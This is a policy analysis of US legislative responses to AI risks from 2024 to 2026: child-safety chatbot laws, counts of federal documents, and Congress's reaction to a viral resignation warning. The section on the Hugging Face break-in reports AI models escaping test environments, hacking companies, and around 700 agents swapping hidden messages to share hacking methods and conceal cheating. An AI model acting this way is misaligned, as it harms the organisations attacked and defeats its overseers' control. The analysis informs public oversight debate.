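Since the period those data cover, chatbot harm to children has become the main shareable harm competing with loss of oversight for attention. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

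In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The same month, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the next day.

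Lawsuits like these give journalists a named child, a grieving family and long extracts from the conversations, and they give legislators witnesses. On 16 September 2025, Hawley chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing at which Garcia, Adam's father Matthew Raine and an anonymous mother described what had happened to their children.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, was well under way by then. State senator Steve Padilla had introduced it in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued and seven months before the Raines did. The events of August and September may have helped it pass, but they did not put the subject on California's agenda.

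Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October. Operators of companion chatbots must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

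Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, the same day. It would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said it could amount to banning minors from using these products. He had also vetoed SB 1047 before signing a milder bill. Sympathetic victims helped get chatbots onto the agenda but did not get the stricter bill signed into law.

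In Congress, the same two senators worked on both risks within six weeks. Hawley held the chatbot hearing on 16 September. On 29 September he and Richard Blumenthal introduced their bill to require government testing of the most advanced systems, and on 28 October they introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify users' ages. Even if the two subjects competed for the senators' attention, both senators still sponsored a bill on each.

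Sponsoring a bill takes little effort, though, and the bills fared differently in committee. A House subcommittee advanced some chatbot bills in December 2025, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill on advanced systems got no markup that year. This is consistent with displacement, but also with the simpler explanation that Congress is less divided over protecting children than over government testing of AI.

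### Federal documents and state laws by type of risk

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed count of which risks the federal government addresses. It covers 684 federal documents on AI, including bills, laws, executive orders and agency guidance, whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model scored each document on 24 risks. A document counted as covering a risk in detail if it set out specific measures, typically in at least a paragraph.

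| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | 332 | 73 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Toxic content | 38 | 17 |
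| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

AI pursuing its own goals is the closest row to loss of oversight, though not an exact match. It comes up in as many documents as toxic content does, and dangerous capabilities come up in three times as many, so federal documents don't simply favour the harms that are easiest to share. Toxic content is more often discussed in detail, perhaps because it is easier to write a rule about, but the gap is only seven documents.

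A bill that died in committee counts the same as a law. The table also combines all six years, so it can't show whether documents on one risk became rarer as those on another became more common.

Judging imbalance requires some measure of how serious each risk is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who chose the three AI risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. They chose weapons and cyberattacks most often (26.8% of experts), followed by concentration of power (23.5%), while 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. By that standard, concentration of power is badly neglected, since only one of the 684 documents treats it in detail, but nothing suggests that a viral harm displaced it. Hung and colleagues think that legislators avoid such subjects because it is hard to agree on how to distribute power and wealth. The survey is an uncertain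 guide, however, because no risk was a top concern for much more than a quarter of the experts.

Promises about AI's benefits may also have led senators to neglect both present and future harms. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses spoke of curing cancer and fighting climate change, and senators repeated these hopes with fewer qualifications. Leach argues that this made present harms seem acceptable for the sake of those benefits. Many participants also treated AI's development as unstoppable. Blumenthal, for example, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

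This was a close reading by one researcher who is openly critical of the industry, and it did not measure how much time each subject took. But state discussions show a similar pattern. *Regulating AI* (2026) reports that 83% of them covered AI's benefits for government services and 58% covered the risks.

The six hearings are a small record of how one subcommittee used its time. After three hearings on general rules for AI in 2023, it held one on journalism and then one on election deepfakes, a shareable harm. Its last hearing, in September 2024, returned to the most advanced models, with former OpenAI insiders among the witnesses. The deepfake hearing used one of the six slots but did not permanently displace the subject of advanced models.

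No published count seems to sort AI bills by both risk and year. Langehennig and Roney, whose collection of state bills is the largest, classified the bills by what they would do rather than by the harm they address. The best available comparison is of state laws passed in the first half of 2026, when states passed many more laws on companion chatbots than on advanced models.

Displacement would produce this pattern, but so would the exemption for child safety in President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws.

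A comparison between states also counts against displacement. California and New York, the first two states with laws on advanced models, were also among the first to regulate companion chatbots, and both did so in 2025. If attention to one subject displaced attention to the other, states that acted early on one should have acted late on the other. Both states are large, with well-staffed legislatures and an interest in regulating technology, so they may legislate more on every subject. But they show that a legislature can act on both risks in the same year.

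### When one risk helps another

A vivid harm might make people more worried about AI in general, much as news of the Gulf conflict made Americans more worried about the recession. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* partly supports this idea. In its message tests on 1,063 people, concern about AI rose when messages described nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. But greater concern about AI doesn't necessarily include concern about loss of oversight, and some of the researchers work for a foundation that campaigns on AI risk.

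The chatbot hearing probably affected, at most, the timing of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill on advanced systems. The bill came 13 days after the hearing, but the two senators had published a framework for licensing advanced AI two years earlier.

Legislators can also put provisions on powerful models in bills on more popular subjects. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, sponsored a bill that would have made developers of the most advanced models publish plans for protecting children and managing catastrophic risks. The White House told Utah's legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which did not become law. Combining the subjects did not protect the part about advanced models, and it may have kept the children's part from getting the exemption that the president's order offered.

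Concerns about loss of oversight have fared better in defence legislation. The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a committee to plan for AI systems more advanced than any that existed, including artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The provision governs the military's own planning and places no duties on AI companies. Cybersecurity bills would be another natural place for rules on loss of oversight, because many federal documents address the security of AI systems, but there is no clear example of such rules becoming law this way.

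The clearest case of concern about one risk helping efforts to address another is the fight over whether Congress should override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state regulation of AI for ten years. Child-safety groups, musicians, state attorneys general and organisations worried about advanced AI all opposed the provision. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with exceptions for child safety, then abandoned it because she thought it still left children unprotected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

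Concern about children thus helped preserve the states' power to regulate advanced models, and California and New York used that power later the same year. Few senators would have fought their own party's leaders over catastrophic risk alone.

Opponents of state regulation have since tried to separate the two subjects. The December 2025 order exempted child safety. However, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that states' AI laws generally remain in force unless Congress overrides them. The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 targeted state laws on AI development, a category that fits rules for advanced models better than rules for companion chatbots. If Congress overrides state AI laws but spares those on child safety, supporters of rules on loss of oversight will lose their most persuasive allies.

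## The September 2026 resignation post and what Congress did

Warnings about loss of oversight seldom spread as widely as a story about one child, but one did in September 2026. The weeks that followed are therefore the best test of how much online attention can get Congress to do about a diffuse risk.

### The post and its reach

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, including four months at Anthropic, and gave up his Anthropic shares when he left. He wrote that both companies were racing to build AI that improves itself, and that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing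 stunt. Sceptics often suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful.

People who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come within a few years. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that Hubinger also put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling systems smarter than their makers. Current employees who repeat the warning under their own names are harder for legislators to dismiss than one former employee, who can easily be written off as disgruntled.

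The Associated Press reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, while The News International reported more than 100 million views "within days". X counts a view each time a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, even if the user doesn't read it, so one person can account for several views. The Associated Press was probably also reporting views, and it referred to several posts, so the number of people was almost certainly smaller. Very few political posts spread this far, but many of the people who saw these live outside the United States, and a view count doesn't show how many voters in any one district saw the warning.

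### The first eight days

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, responded the next day. He said he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican in the House, called for a special session of Congress on AI.

By 11 September, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee on AI, a temporary committee devoted to one subject. Ted Lieu had privately suggested the same to House Democratic leaders.

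In the most serious effort, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill. On 10 September, Semafor reported that they might introduce it the following week. People with knowledge of the talks said that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

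OpenAI also emailed a number of congressional offices on 9 September, urging them to pass a safety law. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry must slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Legislators who spoke up after that weekend could have been responding to Coxon, to the three executives, or to both.

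On 15 September, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI systems. Their reason, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), was that "rogue AI agent swarms" had recently broken into public websites and systems. Sanders had arranged a private briefing for members the next day with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and others.

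The senior Democrat on a congressional committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The lawmaker still supported a select committee, because it would be "a waste" for their own staff to spend time learning about AI when another committee could do it. A lawmaker can therefore support a select committee as a way to avoid working on AI.

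### Which proposals already existed

Most of what members promoted that week was older than the post.

| Proposal | Before 8 September | After 8 September |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill on government testing | Introduced in September 2025 | Sponsors asked leaders for a vote |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | A similar bill cleared committee in the previous Congress; Klobuchar promised a new one in July | Talks with Cruz sped up, but no text appeared that month |
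| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Nathaniel Moran) | Introduced on 23 July | Lieu promoted it |
| FRONTIER Act (Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan) | Draft in June, introduced in July | Sponsors promoted it |
| Pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | Sanders asked companies to pause in August | Sanders announced a bill |
| Kill-switch bill from Senator John Kennedy | No known version | Kennedy sought immediate passage |
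| Select committee on AI | No known public proposal | Gallego proposed one, and House Democrats discussed it |

The Thune–Klobuchar bill matters most, because Thune controls the Senate's schedule. On 30 July, Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). Coxon posted the day after Labor Day, when Klobuchar had said the work would start. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, also described the bill as already in the works, although the resignation had jolted lawmakers.

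Coxon therefore cannot have given the senators the idea, but he may have made them hurry or made Cruz keener to take part. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Cruz cancelled a committee markup on AI before the August recess because he wanted to concentrate on child safety. By mid-September he was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk and considering a new markup. That change fits the claim that the post mattered, though the summer's AI break-ins and the majority leader's bill may also have influenced him.

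The committee chair's cancelled markup is also unusually direct evidence for the claim that shareable harms displace others, because he said he had put off work on advanced AI in favour of children's safety. But the delay was only a few weeks, and committee chairs don't always give their real reasons for cancelling a meeting.

Hawley and Blumenthal had already been asking for a vote on the bill for almost a year when they asked again in their September letter. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, from May 2026 or earlier, quotes Hawley calling the bill "pretty modest".

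The new items were Kennedy's bill, the planned ban on superintelligence and the public campaign for a select committee. Representatives Russell Fry and Suhas Subramanyam also founded a caucus for small AI businesses, and the caucus planned to work on a federal framework for regulating AI. The caucus is an odd response to a warning of extinction, and the two members may well have planned it earlier.

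California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's two bills on independent AI audits on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, but the legislature had already passed both. Counting laws signed before and after the post would therefore misclassify them as responses to it.

### What leaders scheduled instead

House Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled one AI-related bill for the week after the post. The bill dealt narrowly with data centres and had nothing to do with Coxon's warning. Axios reported the plan two days after the post, so Johnson's colleagues had presumably written the bill before then.

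Johnson told CNN on 13 September that Congress should not smother American innovation. On 15 September he said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves. President Trump went further on 14 September, calling the danger a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He could therefore be expected to veto a strict bill, which gave Republicans less reason to write one.

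Republican senators were more divided. Thune kept working with Klobuchar but doubted the bill would get any traction. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no proposal that would get a vote. Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to design the rules first. Several senators told Roll Call that their party had barely discussed regulating AI at its policy lunch on 15 September, a week after the post.

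Members of both parties told the Associated Press that nothing would pass soon. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, pointed out that Congress had not even finished a budget. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) similarly found that more lawmakers were willing to regulate AI but had no quick way to do it.

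On 16 September, Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent, the Senate's one quick way to pass a bill, which it had also used for the Take It Down Act and the DEFIANCE Act. His bill would have required developers to build a kill switch that they, not the government, would control. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that he thought a larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the election. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked Kennedy's bill. Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, praised Paul for objecting and wrote that Congress should understand AI better before regulating it.

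This failure is revealing because public attention should have its greatest effect when a single named senator has to object in public. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, objected to the DEFIANCE Act in June 2024, calling it too broad, but nobody objected the next month and the Senate passed it. Paul objected to a bill on AI control eight days after one of the most widely seen political posts of the year, and a conservative website applauded him. A senator can oppose a kill switch as premature without seeming to defend anyone's abuse. Many people had seen the warning, but they had not agreed on a remedy that a senator would be embarrassed to oppose.

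The House went home early that week and was not due back until after the election, McDaniel (2026) reported on 18 September in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*. Ten days later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

### Why the Senate bill stalled

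The senators agreed that the government should act on catastrophic risks but disagreed on how much it should do. Under the terms Reuters reported in mid-September, developers of the most advanced models would have had a duty of care, meaning they would have had to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged that decision in court. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws.

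Each of these terms could lose the bill votes. Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts, and the negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the talks. She opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard and wanted independent testing. These disagreements were public by 11 September (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*), the same day Solender reported that dozens of members were calling for action.

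On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said the parties had not agreed on a bill, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress. Less than three weeks before the talks stalled, it had seemed possible that a bill would be introduced.

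Anthropic, the company Coxon had left, had been giving lawmakers its own confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained and described on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would test the models, and the companies could pay the evaluators. The draft would also override some state laws.

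These details come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarises Politico's article. Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it reflected proposals the company had promoted since June, three months before the post. The leak put the company on the defensive, according to Gold's *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026).

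Punchbowl, a news site that covers Congress, later reported that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had come close to proposing a bill but put it on hold because of disagreements with Anthropic. The company wanted developers to be required to disclose risks to the public, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek court orders against them. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relays this report and is undated, but the headlines around it suggest late October. If so, the talks had resumed after the standstill in September.

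The report relies on anonymous sources, and senators who can't agree may find it convenient to blame a company. But if it is accurate, one company's objections delayed the Senate bill more than a post with 100 million views sped it up. Anthropic was asking for more disclosure while resisting a stronger enforcement power, so it was not simply for or against regulation.

### The election and the next Congress

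The election affected the bills mostly by limiting the time Congress had to work on them. On 11 September the House had only four working days left before a six-week recess, so members who wanted to act had little time to do more than make statements. If Coxon had resigned in February, committees would have had months to respond.

The election also gave Democrats a reason to promise action later. They were in the minority in both chambers, so they could demand a law without having to write one that could pass. Joe Morelle, a House Democrat from New York, said AI should be a top priority for the next Congress and Republicans should be ashamed of having done nothing.

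House Democrats' main plan was the select committee, which would have subpoena power. Lieu and Bill Foster of Illinois led the effort, and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries was reportedly open to it but had not decided. Some Democrats on existing committees disliked the idea because they would lose control of the subject. Foster said that his voters consistently named AI as one of their top issues, but he was arguing for the committee at the time, and his conversations with voters are weaker evidence than a poll.

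The new Congress does not meet until 3 January 2027, so the House could not create the committee in 2026. Select committees can usually hold hearings but not send bills to the floor, so a committee on AI would start as part of the symbolic agenda. Its investigations could still give other committees material for bills.

The AI industry's super PACs did badly in November, which may make legislators less afraid of sponsoring safety bills. The results do not show which AI risk voters want Congress to address first.

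As of 6 December 2026, the post does not appear to have led to any federal law on the most advanced AI models. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026), a law firm's selective list, shows one enacted law as of 3 August, the Take It Down Act, but leaves out the AI provisions in defence bills. The House passed its defence bill for 2027 in July by 216 votes to 212. The bill would require the Pentagon to keep human commanders responsible for AI-driven uses of force and to set up a system for reporting AI incidents. These provisions concern human control of AI, but the House approved them weeks before Coxon resigned.

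Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January will lapse, including the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but the bills will have to restart the committee process.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents had already hacked several companies that summer. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. They had escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity test for which OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) sets out this sequence.

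In August, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, found that about 700 agents had worked together over seven days. The agents exchanged hidden messages to share hacking methods and conceal cheating. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and halted a major training run.

Because the breach came before the post and concerned the same risk, it could explain much of what Congress did in September. Members had responded to it before Coxon resigned. In August Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development, and Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Johnson for hearings with AI companies' chief executives. Both letters mentioned the summer's incidents. *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker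 dated 8 September, describes the AI Kill Switch Act as a response to hacks by rogue models.

The dates are a problem for this explanation too. On 21 July, the same day OpenAI accepted responsibility for the breach, Warner introduced a bill on testing advanced models, so he cannot have written it in response to that announcement. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days later. They could have drafted a short bill in that time or already had one ready. Obernolte and Trahan had released a draft of their own bill in June. The breach may have influenced when these members introduced their bills without giving them the idea.

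The weeks between the breach and the post give a rough idea of how Congress reacted to the breach alone. From 16 July to 7 September, members introduced at least three bills on the safety of advanced models. In the ten days after the post, the only clear addition was Kennedy's bill, though dozens more members spoke out. The post was followed by fewer bills but more statements than the breach, as one would expect if online attention mostly affects the symbolic agenda. But the comparison is weak, because Congress was away for much of the first period, the second was very short, and members who wanted a bill on the subject in September already had several to support.

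The Hawley–Blumenthal letter is the best evidence that the breach was a cause, since the senators' stated reasons included the hacks but not the resignation. Hawley had also written to Altman about a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face attack, with 16 questions to answer by 1 October. But the letter to congressional leaders came eight weeks after the breach and one week after the post. A hack is a better argument for a bill than a stranger's prediction, so the senators might have cited the hack even if the post had prompted them to write that week.

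The breach may also help explain why the post spread. A warning that AI could escape human control would have sounded more speculative in June than it did in September, after two companies had admitted that their models broke into other organisations' systems. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether the post or the breach caused the reaction, because the post's effect depended partly on the breach.

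### Jan Leike's resignation in 2024

Before Coxon, Jan Leike had also resigned with a public warning, in May 2024. He jointly led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future superhuman systems, and the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week. Leike wrote on X that OpenAI had put new products ahead of safety, and that building machines smarter than people was inherently dangerous. He was much more senior than Coxon, but his posts reached far fewer people.

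If standing mattered more than reach, Leike should have had at least as much effect on Congress as Coxon did. He did not prompt a rush of statements from dozens of members, which is some evidence for the online-attention view.

The News International exaggerates, however, when it claims that Congress ignored Leike and other researchers who had spoken out. In July 2024 five senators sent Altman questions about OpenAI's safety practices and its treatment of employees who raised concerns. That September, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from former OpenAI insiders. In 2025 senators from both parties introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Leike was only one of several people who prompted this interest, and most of the reaction took months.

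Committee votes show a different pattern. On 31 July 2024, less than eleven weeks after Leike's posts, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the earlier Thune–Klobuchar bill. After Coxon's post, the same committee approved nothing in the eight weeks before the election. Leike's posts did not cause the 2024 vote, since Thune and Klobuchar had introduced that bill the previous November. The bill was also much milder than the one they discussed in 2026, and the committee, then chaired by Cantwell, had a full summer to work. Still, the two cases show that widespread public attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for a committee to act on AI.

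The two resignations also differed in more than reach. Coxon gave a date by which everyone might die, while Leike mostly criticised one company's priorities. Coxon's colleagues backed him while still in their jobs. By 2026 AI was much more capable, hundreds of millions more people used it, and models had escaped from tests. The heads of the largest AI companies were publicly asking for restraint. Any of these could explain why more members responded to Coxon, so the comparison can't show how much the 100 million views mattered.

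### What each view gets right

The online-attention view best explains the speed of the first reaction. A post about a diffuse risk with no identifiable deaths went viral, and within three days dozens of members were calling for action. Some of them had presumably given loss of oversight little thought before that week. The view is a poor explanation of what happened next. Johnson scheduled a bill on data centres, one senator stopped the kill-switch bill, and the Senate negotiators could not agree on a text. A defender could reply that attention needs time to work and that the next Congress is the real test. That is possible, but if the test can always be postponed, no result could count against the view.

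Supporters of the insider view can point out that Coxon was himself an insider, and that his colleagues' agreement made the warning credible. OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying on the contents of a law before the post or within a day of it, and the disputes that held up the Senate bill were about testing, enforcement and state laws, subjects on which very few X users had an opinion. The view explains the timing poorly, because AI researchers had been giving members similar warnings in private for years without producing a week like this one. It also explains the outcome poorly, because several of the industry's most powerful executives asked for restraint and Congress still did not act. However, the industry was divided, and Trump and Johnson had sided with the part that wanted fewer rules.

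The outcome fits the view that events and institutions are decisive. Drafts were ready and a frightening event had occurred, but the Speaker and the president were unwilling, and the policy window closed with the recess. Anyone who had checked those conditions on 8 September would have predicted that members of Congress would make statements but pass no law. Yet the largest reaction came after the resignation post, which reported no new event, rather than after the breach. Congress's long summer break may account for some of this delay, but the rest is hard to explain without the post.

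This case fits all three views because the causes they propose were all present. An insider wrote the post, it went viral, and it warned of a danger that a recent event had made believable. It also appeared just as senators returned to a bill they had promised to advance. To separate the causes, researchers would need cases with only one of them, such as an equally popular warning from someone with no standing, or a serious breach that few people discussed online.

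Congress passed nothing on advanced AI in September 2026, but it had passed almost nothing on the subject before, so its inaction is weak evidence that the post had no effect. Even an excellent study of that month would find the inaction almost impossible to interpret. If Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar do pass a bill in 2027, it will be equally hard to tell whether the post brought it forward, the companies' draft shaped it, or a new majority or another breach made the difference.
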